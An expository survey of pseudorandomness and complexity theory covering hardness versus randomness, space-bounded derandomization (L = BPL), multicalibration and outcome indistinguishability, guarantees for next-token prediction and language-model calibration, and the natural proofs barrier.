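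In the general design, any two of the selections for the m output bits share at most about log₂ m bits, so each table has at most about m entries. The predictor is larger than the original test by about m² table entries, plus a little wiring. If f is hard for circuits of the predictor's size, the generator fools the test.

Suppose a randomised algorithm uses m random bits and is right with probability 2/3. For any fixed input, the algorithm is a test of its random bits, with the input built in as advice. If the generator fools this test to within 0.1, the algorithm is right on at least 56 percent of the seeds, so a deterministic algorithm can run it on every seed and take the majority answer. When f resists circuits of size 2^(cℓ) for some c > 0, the seed length can be proportional to log m. The number of seeds is then polynomial in m, so the deterministic algorithm runs in polynomial time.

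Impagliazzo and Wigderson weakened the assumption in 1997. They showed that if some function f is computable in time 2^(O(ℓ)), but computing it correctly on every input requires circuits of size 2^(cℓ), then every problem that a randomised algorithm can solve in polynomial time also has a deterministic polynomial-time algorithm. In a later proof, Sudan, Trevisan and Vadhan encode f's truth table with an error-correcting code. They then convert any circuit that is correct on slightly more than half of the encoded table into a somewhat larger circuit that computes f on every input.

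The converse also holds. If a generator of this kind has a d-bit seed, then recognising the first d + 1 bits of its outputs must be a hard problem, because a small circuit that did so would have an advantage of at least 1/2 by the seed-counting argument. Researchers call this equivalence *hardness versus randomness*. A proof that certain functions need large circuits would show that no polynomial-time algorithm needs random bits.

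Some results in this area assume the randomised exponential-time hypothesis, which extends the refuted hypothesis about 3-SAT to algorithms that toss coins. Chen, Rothblum, Tell and Yogev showed in 2020 that this hypothesis would make randomness nearly unnecessary on average. The deterministic algorithm that Computational Complexity discusses refutes the randomised version too, so these results rest on a false premise, though their conclusions may still be true. The algorithm does not refute the assumption of Impagliazzo and Wigderson, because that assumption allows the hard function to be any function computable in exponential time, and many of these look harder than 3-SAT.

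For constant-depth circuits, the Nisan–Wigderson method needs no assumption, because Håstad proved that small circuits of this kind can predict parity hardly better than by guessing. Nisan used parity as f. For n output bits, his seed length is a power of log n, with an exponent that depends on the depth. Parity tests, however, detect this generator easily. If f is parity in the grid example, each of the 125 outputs is a sum of some of the 25 seed bits, so at least 2^100 − 1 nonempty sets of outputs always have an even sum. A test that checks whether any one of these sets has an even sum has advantage 1/2.

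Constant-depth circuits are harder to fool when they also have parity gates. Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, describes a new generator that fools them, by Chattopadhyay, Hatami and four colleagues. They derived it from stronger limits on how well low-degree polynomials can predict certain functions. Fortnow used the generator to answer a question he had asked in the 1990s about computations that count solutions modulo 2. He showed that a random oracle gives these computations no more power than ordinary coin tosses do.

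### L = RL = BPL

The question of whether randomness helps algorithms with very little memory now has an answer. *L* is the class of yes-or-no problems that a deterministic algorithm can solve with memory proportional to log n on inputs of length n, which is enough to store a few counters and pointers into the input but not a copy of it. *BPL* allows the algorithm to toss coins and to be wrong with probability up to 1/3, as long as it always halts. *RL* lies between them and allows errors only when the right answer is yes.

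In 2022, Hoza's *Recent Progress on Derandomizing Space-Bounded Computation* called L = BPL a common conjecture. The best general method known at the time, from an earlier paper by Hoza, needed memory of order log^(3/2) n/√(log log n), according to *SC Derandomization for Regular ROBPs and Models Beyond BPL* (2026). For n = 2^64, ignoring constant factors, enumerating Nisan's seeds takes 4,096 bits of memory and Hoza's method takes 209, while 64 would be enough if the conjecture is true.

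OpenAI proved that L = RL = BPL in a manuscript released on 6 October 2026 with several hundred others. By 15 October there was also a proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) had just explained why theorems about complexity classes are so laborious to formalise. Even the obvious fact that a machine can add two strings bit by bit in polynomial time takes a lot of work to prove in Lean. Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, reports that the formal theorem covers machines with several tapes that toss a fresh coin at each step and halt in polynomial time for every sequence of tosses.

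OpenAI's proof gives an algorithm that reads the program it derandomises. It works on the program's *configuration graph*, which has one vertex for each possible state of the memory and the reading positions, and arrows labelled with the probabilities of moving between them. Suppose a program starts in A. On heads it moves to B, and on tails it rejects. From B, it accepts on heads and moves to C on tails. From C, it accepts on heads and rejects on tails. Working backwards, the acceptance probability is 1/2 from C, 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4 from B, and 3/8 from A. In general, the list p of acceptance probabilities satisfies

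p = e + Sp, and therefore p = (I − S)^(−1) e,

where e lists the probabilities of accepting in the next step, S contains the probabilities of moving to another configuration, and I is the identity matrix.

Solving these equations is easy in polynomial time but hard in logarithmic memory, because there are polynomially many configurations and the algorithm can't write down the list p. Earlier methods squared the matrix repeatedly or used generators to estimate its powers. As Xie describes it, the new algorithm transforms the graph in stages. Each stage transfers some of the transition probability into the vector e and splits configurations with large entries into copies. This reduces the largest entry by a chosen factor, while the number of active configurations at most doubles. After about log n stages, all entries are small, and the graph still has only polynomially many vertices. The sampling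 steps share a random string of length proportional to log n, so a deterministic algorithm needs to try only polynomially many settings.

None of this produces a generator that fools small-memory tests. A generator's list of output strings must be fixed before anyone chooses the test, and the same list must work for every test in the class, so we can use it on a program we can run but not read. OpenAI's algorithm, however, needs the program's configuration graph and returns an estimate for that one program. In the example, it would compute 3/8 from the graph's arrows, without choosing any coin sequences to run the program on.

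A generator with a seed proportional to log n would have been enough to prove L = BPL, since an algorithm could try every seed within the allowed memory. Knowing that L = BPL does not give us such a generator. The new algorithm can help find a good coin sequence for a given program, by always choosing the toss that leads to the configuration with the higher acceptance probability, but another program may reject that sequence. Supplying bits to an unknown small-memory test still requires a construction like Nisan's.

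The theorem also assumes that the program reads each coin toss only once and must store any toss it needs later. *High Precision Multiplicative-Error Approximation of #SAC^1 Functions in Logspace Uniform AC^1* (Cheng, Huang and Wu, 2026) studies machines that can read each random bit up to k times, for a constant k. Rereading makes different parts of a run depend on the same bits. Impagliazzo, Nisan and Wigderson designed a generator for this model in 1994, with a seed of order log² n. If the constant factor in the seed length is 1, trying every seed for n = 2^20 would take about 2^400 runs.

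Cheng and colleagues read the program and estimate how many coin sequences lead it to accept, without using the generator. Circuits of polynomial size and depth proportional to log n can do this with a very small relative error, which is a stronger guarantee than BPL requires. An estimate within 1 percent of the true acceptance probability can distinguish a program that never accepts from one that accepts with probability 2^−1000, but an estimate that may be off by 0.01 cannot.

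## Models that match their data for every test in a class

The generators in the last section imitate random bits. Data such as medical records or written text may come from sources far too complicated to compute. Even so, there is always a fairly simple model whose output no test in a given class can distinguish from the data. The model's size depends on the tests and on the advantage we allow them, not on how complicated the source is.

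### Correcting a model until no test succeeds

Let g(x) be the probability that a patient with record x survives for five years, and let h(x) be a model's estimate of it. A tester receives the record of a random patient and an outcome, 1 for survival or 0 for death. The outcome is 1 with probability g(x) if it is real, and with probability h(x) if it comes from the model. For a test D, let f(x) = D(x, 1) − D(x, 0), which measures how the test's answer depends on the outcome. The advantage of D is then

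| E[ f(x) · (g(x) − h(x)) ] |,

where E is the average over patients.

Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan proved in *Regularity, Boosting, and Efficiently Simulating Every High-Entropy Distribution* (2009) that for every function g, even a random one, every class of tests and every ε > 0, there is an h for which no test in the class has an advantage greater than ε. This h combines on the order of 1/ε² tests from the class, so if the tests are circuits of size s, its size is on the order of s/ε².

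One of their proofs builds the model in a loop. We start with a crude model, such as h(x) = 1/2 for everyone, and look for a test f with advantage above ε. If there is one, we choose the sign of f so that the average of f · (g − h) is positive, add ε · f(x) to h(x) for every x, and replace values below 0 with 0 and values above 1 with 1. We repeat this until no test has advantage above ε.

The loop has to stop because each round reduces the mean squared error E[(g − h)²]. Adding εf changes this error by

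−2ε · E[f · (g − h)] + ε² · E[f²].

The first term is below −2ε² because the test succeeded, and the second is at most ε² because f lies between −1 and 1. The error therefore falls by more than ε². Cutting off values outside the range from 0 to 1 can only bring h closer to g, which lies in that range. Since the error is at most 1 at the start and can never be negative, there are at most 1/ε² rounds. (Trevisan and colleagues cut off only the final sum, which makes h simpler but requires an extra term in the proof.)

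For example, suppose two genetic markers, A and B, divide patients into four equally common groups. The class contains every test that reads the outcome and one of the markers, and ε is 0.05.

| | True probability | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both markers | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Only A | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Only B | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
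| Neither | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Best one-marker advantage | | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Mean squared error | | 0.0950 | 0.0825 | 0.0750 | 0.0675 |

The test that succeeds in rounds 1 and 2 outputs 1 if the patient has marker A and survives, or lacks it and dies. In round 3, the same test with marker B in place of A succeeds. After that, no test that uses a single marker has an advantage above 0.05. The general bound for this ε is 400 rounds, but three are enough here.

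The finished model is still wrong about all four groups. A test that reads both markers can output 1 if a patient with both markers or neither survives, or if a patient with exactly one dies. This test's advantage is 0.25, the full statistical distance between the real outcomes and the model's.

The loop produces a model somewhat larger than the tests it fools, which is unavoidable in general. For every size s, Trevisan and colleagues found a function g such that every model of size s fails against some slightly larger test. That test computes g and checks whether the outcome matches it, which gives the test an advantage of at least 0.45.

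Dwork and Tankala (2025), in *Supersimulators*, avoid this limit by letting the model's size depend on g. They show that every g with values 0 and 1 has a model of some size s that no test of size up to s^100 can distinguish from g with advantage above 1/10. If a test succeeds against a model, we use that test to correct the model, then try still larger tests on the new, larger model. The error falls in every round, so some model must eventually pass. Their upper limit on its size is n^(10^300) for n-bit inputs, so the result has no direct practical use.

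### Predictions of one-off events

A patient either survives the five years or does not, and if the records are detailed enough, no two patients have the same one. Nobody can then check a prediction of 70 percent by counting identical cases. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) proposes that a predictor should instead satisfy the following standard: no test in the class can distinguish patients with their real outcomes from patients with outcomes drawn at random according to the predictions. Applying this standard doesn't require anyone to know the true probability, or even to believe that there is one.

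Suppose half of all patients are certain to survive and the other half are certain to die, but no efficient algorithm can tell from a patient's record which half they belong to. A predictor that gives everyone a survival probability of 1/2 passes every efficient test, even though it is off by 1/2 for every patient. Dwork and colleagues conclude that an observer with limited computing power cannot recover the true laws behind the data from observation alone.

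The strictness of the standard depends on what the tester can see. Dwork and colleagues define four levels of access, using the example of a medical board that audits a survival predictor. The sizes below are for tests of size s, up to constant factors, except in the last row.

| Level | What the board can use | Size of a predictor that passes |
|---|---|---|
| No access | Records and outcomes | s/ε² |
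| Sample access | Also the prediction for each patient in the sample | s/ε² |
| Oracle access | Also up to q predictions for patients of its choice | s · q^(O(1/ε²)) |
| Code access | Also the predictor's code | d^(2^(O(1/ε²))) for d-bit records and polynomial-size tests |

### Multicalibration

A board without access to the predictions can check whether they are right on average in particular groups of patients. For a group S, the test outputs 1 if the patient belongs to S and survives. Passing this test for every group in a collection is called *multiaccuracy*. *Multicalibration* is stricter and requires that about 70 percent of the patients in S who receive a prediction of 0.7 survive, and likewise for every other predicted value and every group in the collection. Dwork and colleagues prove that multiaccuracy is equivalent to outcome indistinguishability with no access, and multicalibration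 to outcome indistinguishability with sample access, for closely related groups and tests.

The model in the table of markers shows the difference. It is multiaccurate to within the permitted error for groups defined by one marker. But its four predictions are different, so a board that sees them can tell the groups apart without seeing any markers. For instance, all patients with a prediction of 0.65 survive. A test that uses only the prediction and the outcome can reach the full advantage of 0.25.

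*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced multicalibration to protect against discrimination, since a predictor can be calibrated for the whole population while overestimating one group's risk and underestimating another's. It also proved that a multicalibrated predictor needs to be only slightly more complex than the descriptions of the groups, if the groups are not too small.

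### Why query access makes the task harder

The same loop works when tests have oracle access to the predictor, but the model grows much faster. Each correction now includes a test that queries the current predictor, so the new predictor must contain a copy of the old one for each query. With ten queries per test, ten rounds multiply the size by about 10^10.

Dwork and colleagues give evidence that this growth can't be avoided. They construct data whose outcomes are answers to a moderately hard problem and to progressively harder versions of it. A test can check an answer to a harder version by querying the predictor on several easier ones. A fast test can therefore check answers it could not compute by itself, and a predictor can pass only by solving the hard versions.

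Their proof assumes that counting groups of k mutually connected points in a network of n points takes time n^(Ω(k)). The Exponential Time Hypothesis implies this, but OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the hypothesis in October 2026, which removes one reason to believe the assumption. They also prove a lower bound for much smaller ε, which assumes only that algorithms with polynomial memory can solve some problem that randomised polynomial-time algorithms cannot.

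They therefore argue that auditors of risk scores in courts should at least be able to query the predictor. Auditors also need to choose their queries after seeing the case. If auditors make all their queries beforehand and keep only a fixed-length summary, a test with sample access and that summary built in can do everything they can.

### Next-token training

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next *token*, a word or part of a word, given the text so far. Training reduces its *log loss*, the average of −log q, where q is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Training doesn't include a list of tests to pass, but a test that distinguishes the model's output from its data can be used to reduce the loss. So no such test exists for a model whose loss is already as low as possible.

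*Why GANs are overkill for NLP* (2022) proves that minimising the loss and minimising distinguishability are equivalent if the models and the tests have similar power. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) applies the argument to yes-or-no predictions. If a calibration test finds a gap of β, a correction reduces the squared loss by at least β². A slightly larger network can include this correction, so if the best network of a given size fails the test, the best slightly larger network has a noticeably lower loss. This can happen at only a few sizes, because the loss can't fall below zero.

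Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, extend this to tests that read several tokens. The tester sees the beginning of a real document and then k more tokens, either from the same document or from the model. The tests are recurrent neural networks with at most ℓ nodes and a limited running time. These networks read text one token at a time and update a memory as they go.

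Suppose a test outputs 1 on the model's continuations more often than on real ones, with advantage α. We can correct the model by multiplying its probability by e^(−α) for every k-token continuation on which the test outputs 1, then rescaling so the probabilities add up to 1. Doing this for each k-token block of the document, with a suitable starting point for the first block, lowers the loss per token by at least α²/4k. Cao and Vempala show that a moderately larger recurrent network can compute the corrected probabilities. So if the next size up reduces the lowest possible loss by less than ε²/4k, no test in the class has an advantage above ε against the smaller network.

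A model that assigns equal probability to every token in a vocabulary of size V has a loss of log V, so the loss can fall by ε²/4k at most 4k · log V/ε² times. Cao and Vempala choose the first size at random from a range ten times as long, so with probability at least 0.9 they need to train only two networks. For a fixed vocabulary, the final network has on the order of k²(ℓ + k)/ε⁴ nodes, however long the documents are.

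The constants are large. For a vocabulary of two tokens, k = 10, ε = 0.1 and tests with up to 990 nodes, the formula gives a network of between about 10^11 and 1.6 × 10^13 nodes. Running time is a much bigger problem, because the corrected model has to sum over all possible k-token continuations, and each further correction multiplies the work. In the same example, the network's running time limit is more than 2^45,000 steps per token.

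If factoring is hard, a model needs a long running time to match some data. One example is a set of documents that each give a large number followed by its prime factors. A small test can multiply the factors and check that they are prime, so a model given only the number would have to factor it to pass. Such documents are easy to generate by picking the primes first and multiplying them, but a next-token model has to produce the number before the factors.

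Cao and Vempala also assume that training finds the network with the lowest loss at each size. Gradient descent, the usual training method, doesn't guarantee this. They define the loss as an average over the true distribution of documents and leave open how many sample documents would be enough. Their theorem covers recurrent networks, but most current language models are transformers.

Starting every test from a real document and limiting it to k tokens avoids errors that build up over a long text. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi and Block (2025) study whole sequences when no model in the class fits the data exactly. They prove that training with any next-token-type objective can produce an error larger than that of the best model in the class by a factor proportional to the sequence length.

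### Guarantees without a training assumption

*Defensive Generation* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) replaces training with an algorithm that updates its predictions after every token. The algorithm works for text from any source, even if an adversary chooses the tokens. In the paper's language example, a fixed network turns the text so far into a list of numbers called an embedding. Each test gives every possible next token a score that depends linearly on the embedding, then compares the average score of the real tokens with the average the model predicted.

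After T tokens, the difference for every such test is at most 4w · √(G/T), where w measures the size of the test's weights and G is the largest squared length of an embedding. If w and G are both 1, the difference after a million tokens is at most 0.004. The bound covers infinitely many tests at once, but all of them are linear in the embedding, so they could miss a pattern that the embedding doesn't capture.

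### Testing trained language models

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models are calibrated about the meaning of their answers. They sampled 50 answers to each question and grouped those that meant the same thing, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". They took the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. If the model is calibrated, the most common answer should be right on about 70 percent of the questions where its share is 70 percent.

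They prove that a model is calibrated in this sense exactly when no confidence-based reweighting of its most common answer would reduce the log loss. They then assume that ordinary training finds every improvement that is easy for the model to learn. This assumption is weaker than Cao and Vempala's assumption that training finds the best network of a given size. It predicts that a base model, one trained only to predict text, will be well calibrated as long as it can estimate how its answers will be distributed before it starts writing.

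In more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly. Many models trained further to follow instructions were overconfident. In one family of models, supervised training on example answers preserved calibration fairly well. Further training with Direct Preference Optimization, which learns from comparisons between answers and doesn't minimise log loss, damaged it. Reasoning step by step before answering also broke calibration on mathematics problems. Base models that reasoned this way on school-level problems were underconfident, because their most common answer was almost always right but made up well below 100 percent of their answers.

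*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) compares a model's log loss on human text with its *entropy*, the average of −log q on text that the model itself generates. The two should be equal if the model matches its data, but the entropy per token increases as the generated text gets longer, and the quality of the text declines. Errors built up at a similar rate across models from 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. Anyone who can read the model's probabilities can use this drift as a test. The drift doesn't contradict Cao and Vempala's theorem, because it builds up as the model continues its own earlier output, while their tests always start from a real document.

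### Passing every test and still being wrong

A model can pass by memorising samples. Trevisan and colleagues note that a list of random samples from a source fools all circuits of size s if its length is s times a suitable polynomial in 1/ε. A model that outputs random entries from this list would pass every test of that size on a single sample, but it could never produce anything new. A tester who collected enough outputs would start to see repeats. To exclude such models, Trevisan and colleagues require the model to be as spread out as the source, meaning that no output may have a probability above a fixed limit. There is still a model that meets this requirement and fools the tests, but its size also depends on how far the source is from uniform.

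Training a model directly against a tester has the same limit. In a *generative adversarial network*, one neural network generates samples and another, the discriminator, tries to distinguish them from real data. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn't Imply Distribution Learning for GANs*, assume that there are secure pseudorandom generators in which each output bit depends on only a few seed bits. They construct small generator networks whose output is far from the target distribution, although no polynomial-size *Lipschitz* discriminator can detect the difference. Lipschitz discriminators, a standard kind, are those whose output cannot change too sharply when the input changes slightly. Even perfect training against all such discriminators could therefore produce the wrong distribution.

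A guarantee of indistinguishability must state which tests it covers. *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026) defines such a guarantee for *distillation*, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher. A tester sends prompts to one of the two models and guesses which one is answering. The definition specifies the distribution of prompts, the number of queries, the computing time and the class of testers. A student that passes may still behave differently from its teacher on prompts that this distribution almost never produces.

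## The natural proofs barrier

A secure pseudorandom function passes every efficient test for randomness, including tests designed for other purposes. Razborov and Rudich pointed out in 1994 that most known proofs that a function is hard for some class of circuits contain such a test. Such a proof can't work against circuits powerful enough to compute secure pseudorandom functions, because its test would distinguish those functions from random ones.

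### Functions that need large circuits

A *circuit lower bound* is a proof that no circuit of a given kind and size computes a particular function. Every problem solvable in polynomial time has polynomial-size circuits, so a proof that some NP problem has none would show that P ≠ NP.

Most Boolean functions need large circuits. There are 2^1,048,576 functions from 20 bits to one bit, but fewer than 2^652,000 circuits with 20,000 two-input gates, so almost every 20-bit function needs more gates than that. Proving that a specific function in NP needs large circuits is difficult. In 2022, Li and Yang set the record for unrestricted circuits with a lower bound of only about 3.1n gates for n input bits.

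Researchers have done much better against weak circuits, often by finding a property that simple functions lack. In the early 1980s Furst, Saxe and Sipser, and independently Ajtai, proved that constant-depth circuits of polynomial size cannot compute parity. They fixed most of the inputs to random values. An AND gate outputs 0 if any of its inputs is 0, and an OR gate outputs 1 if any of its inputs is 1, so random values simplify a circuit with many inputs per gate layer by layer. When the number of inputs n is large, some choice of values for all but √n of them makes the circuit constant. Parity does not become constant, because flipping any remaining input changes the answer.

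This proof uses the property that a function stays non-constant however we fix all but √n of its inputs. Parity has this property, but functions with small constant-depth circuits do not.

### Constructive, large and useful

Razborov and Rudich defined three conditions on a property of n-bit functions. The property is *constructive* if an algorithm can decide whether a function has it from the function's truth table in time 2^(O(n)), which is polynomial in the table's 2^n entries. It is *large* if at least a 2^(−O(n)) fraction of all n-bit functions have it. It is *useful* against a class of circuits if, for large enough n, no function with polynomial-size circuits in that class has it. A *natural proof* is a lower bound proof that explicitly or implicitly uses a property satisfying all three conditions.

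The parity proof is natural. Its property is useful by the argument above. It is also constructive. There are at most 3^n ways to set each input to 0, set it to 1 or leave it free, and checking each way takes at most 2^n look-ups, so the total is at most 6^n, less than (2^n)^2.6.

The case n = 36, where six inputs stay free, illustrates that the property is large. There are about 2.1 × 10^15 ways to choose the other 30 inputs and their values. Each leaves 64 entries of the truth table, which for a random function are all equal with probability 2^−63. By the union bound, at most 0.023 percent of functions become constant under at least one of these choices, so nearly every function shares this property with parity.

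### How the property breaks a pseudorandom function

Suppose there are pseudorandom functions with subexponential hardness, meaning that for keys of length k and some fixed ε > 0, no tester that runs in time 2^(k^ε) has an advantage above 2^(−k^ε). The tree construction gives such functions if a pseudorandom generator with subexponential hardness exists.

Suppose also that some natural property is useful against general circuits of polynomial size. Deciding the property takes time 2^(bn), and a 2^(−an) fraction of functions have it, for constants a and b. We choose c so that cε > 1 and use pseudorandom functions F_s with n-bit inputs and keys of length k = n^c.

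For each key s, a circuit with s built in can compute F_s. Its size is polynomial in k, and therefore in n, since c is a constant. Because the property is useful, no F_s has it once n is large.

A tester can now query its oracle on all 2^n inputs, write down the truth table and output 1 if the function has the property. On F_s it never outputs 1. On a random function it does so with probability at least 2^(−an), which is therefore its advantage. The whole test takes time 2^(O(n)), but F_s should resist every tester that runs in time

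2^(k^ε) = 2^(n^(c·ε)).

Since c · ε is greater than 1, n^(c·ε) eventually exceeds any constant times n. For large n, the tester therefore runs within the time limit in the hardness assumption and has a larger advantage than the assumption allows, which is a contradiction. So if such pseudorandom functions exist, no natural property is useful against polynomial-size circuits.

For example, let ε = 1/4 and c = 5, and suppose the test takes 2^(3n) steps and a 2^−n fraction of functions has the property. At n = 256, the key has 2^40 bits, about a trillion. No test running within 2^1024 steps should distinguish the function from a random one with an advantage above 2^−1024, but this test takes 2^768 steps and has an advantage of 2^−256.

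Ordinary polynomial-time security would not be enough for this argument, because 2^n exceeds every polynomial in the key length n^c. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis does not contradict the stronger assumption. According to Computational Complexity, the new 3-SAT algorithm takes time 2^(O(n log log n/√log n)), and that bound eventually exceeds 2^(n^ε) for every fixed ε below 1.

Razborov and Rudich showed, without any unproven assumption, that no natural proof can establish that discrete logarithms need circuits of exponential size. If the statement is false, it has no proof, and if it is true, discrete logarithms give pseudorandom functions strong enough to rule out a natural proof.

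### Pseudorandom functions in shallow circuits

The argument applies to any class of circuits that can compute pseudorandom functions of the required strength. The tree construction runs its generator n times in a row, so its circuit depth grows with n. The construction therefore doesn't show whether the barrier applies to constant-depth circuits.

Naor and Reingold found a much shallower function in 1997. Its key consists of secret numbers a_0, a_1, ..., a_n. For an input x, we multiply a_0 by each a_i for which bit x_i is 1, then raise a public number g to the power of this product, modulo a prime p.

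As a toy example, let p = 23 and g = 2, with secret numbers a_0 = 4, a_1 = 3, a_2 = 5 and a_3 = 7. The input 101 selects a_1 and a_3, so the exponent is a_0 · a_1 · a_3 = 4 · 3 · 7 = 84 and the output is 2^84 modulo 23, which is 13. Without a_0, the input 000 would always give g, and one query would be enough to tell the function from a random one.

This is a version of the tree construction. At step i, an input bit of 0 leaves the current value unchanged and a 1 raises it to the power a_i. The proof relies on the *decisional Diffie–Hellman* assumption that an efficient test given g, g^a and g^b cannot tell g^(ab) from a random power of g.

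Unlike the steps in the general tree, these can be done all at once. A circuit can multiply the selected numbers together, then combine stored values of g, g², g⁴ and so on to get the final power. Circuits with *threshold gates*, which output 1 if at least a certain number of their inputs are 1, can multiply many numbers in a constant number of layers. (A natural property concerns functions with one output bit, so the argument uses one hashed bit of the result.)

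If the Diffie–Hellman assumption holds with subexponential hardness, no natural proof can show that a function needs more than polynomial size in constant-depth threshold circuits or any more powerful class. This barrier would remain even though a quantum computer could break Naor and Reingold's pseudorandom function with Shor's algorithm for discrete logarithms, because the test in a natural proof is a classical algorithm.

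The barrier does not apply to constant-depth circuits with only AND, OR and NOT gates, because they are too weak to compute pseudorandom functions of the strength it requires. The parity lower bound for these circuits gives a test that breaks every candidate they can compute. Razborov and Smolensky's lower bounds for circuits that also count modulo a fixed prime are natural proofs too.

In 2016 Carmosino, Impagliazzo, Kabanets and Kolokolova showed how to turn natural properties into learning algorithms. They use an unknown function from the circuit class being learned as the hard function in the Nisan–Wigderson generator. The generator's output, read as a truth table, then has a small circuit, so it lacks the natural property that many random functions have. A test for the property therefore distinguishes the output from a random function, and the Nisan–Wigderson proof converts this test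 into a circuit that predicts the unknown function. For constant-depth circuits that count modulo a prime, their algorithm queries the unknown function and runs in slightly more than polynomial time.

### Proofs that avoid natural properties

A lower bound can avoid the barrier if its property is not large. Diagonalization does this by constructing a function that differs from every member of a list. One example is the function whose truth table, for each n, is the alphabetically first one that no circuit with n^10 gates can produce. Counting circuits shows that such a truth table exists for large n. The property of being this function is useless as a test for randomness, since only one of the 2^(2^n) functions has it.

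Nobody knows how to compute this function within NP. Kannan showed in 1982 that for every fixed k, some function at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, a little above NP, needs more than n^k gates. This is much weaker than a bound that exceeds every polynomial for a function in NP.

Diagonalization also has a barrier, called *relativization*. Many diagonal arguments would still work if every algorithm could consult the same oracle. *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026), a post by the theorist Bill Gasarch on Computational Complexity, gives the standard example, which is that P equals NP with some oracles but not with others. No argument that works for every oracle can therefore settle whether P equals NP.

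In 2011, Williams got past both obstacles for constant-depth circuits with gates that count modulo a fixed number such as 6. He proved that polynomial-size circuits of this kind cannot solve every problem in NEXP, the class of problems whose answers an algorithm can check in exponential time.

His proof begins with an algorithm that decides whether a circuit of this kind ever outputs 1, and does so somewhat faster than trying all 2^n inputs. Suppose that such circuits could solve every problem in NEXP. By an earlier theorem of Impagliazzo, Kabanets and Wigderson, whenever the answer to such a problem is yes, some small circuit describes a proof of that answer, even if the proof is about 2^n bits long. A machine that is allowed to guess could guess the small circuit, then use the fast algorithm to check that the proof contains no error. It would solve every problem that guessing machines can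 solve in time 2^n, but in noticeably less time, which diagonalization shows is impossible.

The barrier may never have applied to these circuits, since no standard assumption was known to give pseudorandom functions of the required strength in this class. Williams's result therefore shows a way to prove lower bounds without a large property, but it does not show that the method works where the barrier definitely applies.

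In 2013 he showed that avoiding constructivity would be much less promising. For typical circuit classes, a lower bound for NEXP holds if and only if some constructive property is useful against the class. The property doesn't have to be large, and the algorithm that decides it may need a few bits of advice.

*Polynomial identity testing*, which asks whether an algebraic circuit computes the zero polynomial, gives another route from algorithms to lower bounds. *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* (2026) uses a low-degree version of this problem to prove that at least one of several statements is true, without determining which. The first statement is a nearly maximal circuit lower bound for NE, the class of problems whose answers an algorithm can check in time 2^(O(n)).

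### How much the barrier explains

Razborov and Rudich argued that largeness is hard to avoid with the usual methods. Many proofs assign each function f a number μ(f) that measures its complexity. This number is at most 1 for an input bit or its negation, and combining two functions with AND or OR gives at most the sum of their numbers. A function computed by a formula with s occurrences of input bits therefore has μ at most s, so a function with a large μ needs a large formula.

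Suppose we find a function f with μ(f) = t. Pick a random function g and let h = f ⊕ g. Then

f = (g AND NOT h) OR (NOT g AND h),

so μ(f) is at most the sum of the numbers for g, h and their two negations. At least one of these must be t/4 or more. Each of the four is, on its own, a uniformly random function, so at least a quarter of all functions have μ of at least t/4. A measure of this kind that proves one function hard proves that many others are nearly as hard.

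Chow found in 2011 that the barrier depends on how large the property must be. Under the same pseudorandomness assumption, he constructed a useful property that is decidable in nearly linear time and holds for a 2^(−q(n)) fraction of functions, where q grows somewhat faster than any polynomial. This fraction is far below the 2^(−O(n)) that Razborov and Rudich require, but it still amounts to a huge number of the 2^(2^n) functions. So a property can hold for far more than a single diagonal function and still escape the barrier.

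Ruling out one technique also does not explain why a problem is hard. Gasarch writes that researchers would like to prove that all known techniques are insufficient, which no barrier result does. He says ten years of failed attempts by AI would "probably not" be evidence of this, partly because AI may miss connections between different parts of mathematics.

In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow attributes the difficulty to a more basic lack of understanding. A proof that P ≠ NP would have to show, among much else, that no setting of a neural network's weights efficiently finds large groups of mutual friends in a social network, and researchers cannot yet explain why neural networks work as well as they do. The natural proofs barrier is compatible with this view, since it rules out a large family of arguments without showing what should replace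 them.

### The algebraic version

Valiant proposed in the late 1970s that lower bounds might be easier to prove for polynomials. An *algebraic circuit* starts with variables and constants, and each gate adds or multiplies two earlier results. The standard test case compares the *determinant* of a matrix with its *permanent*, which has the same terms but no minus signs. For a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc.

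The class *VP* contains families of polynomials with polynomially many variables, polynomial degree and polynomial-size algebraic circuits. *VNP* contains the sums one gets from a VP polynomial by setting some of its variables to 0 and 1 in every possible way and adding up the results. Such a sum can have exponentially many terms. As Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains, the determinant is in VP, and the permanent is one of the hardest polynomials in VNP. So VP equals VNP exactly when the permanent has small circuits. (This excludes number systems of *characteristic 2*, where 1 + 1 = 0. There, adding is the same as subtracting, so the permanent equals the determinant.)

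A natural proof about polynomials uses their coefficients instead of a truth table. For example, if we allow complex coefficients, the quadratic ax² + bxy + cy² is the square of a linear expression exactly when its discriminant b² − 4ac is 0. The discriminant of xy is 1, so xy is not a square. This proves a tiny lower bound using a polynomial in the coefficients that is 0 on every "simple" case but not on the "hard" one.

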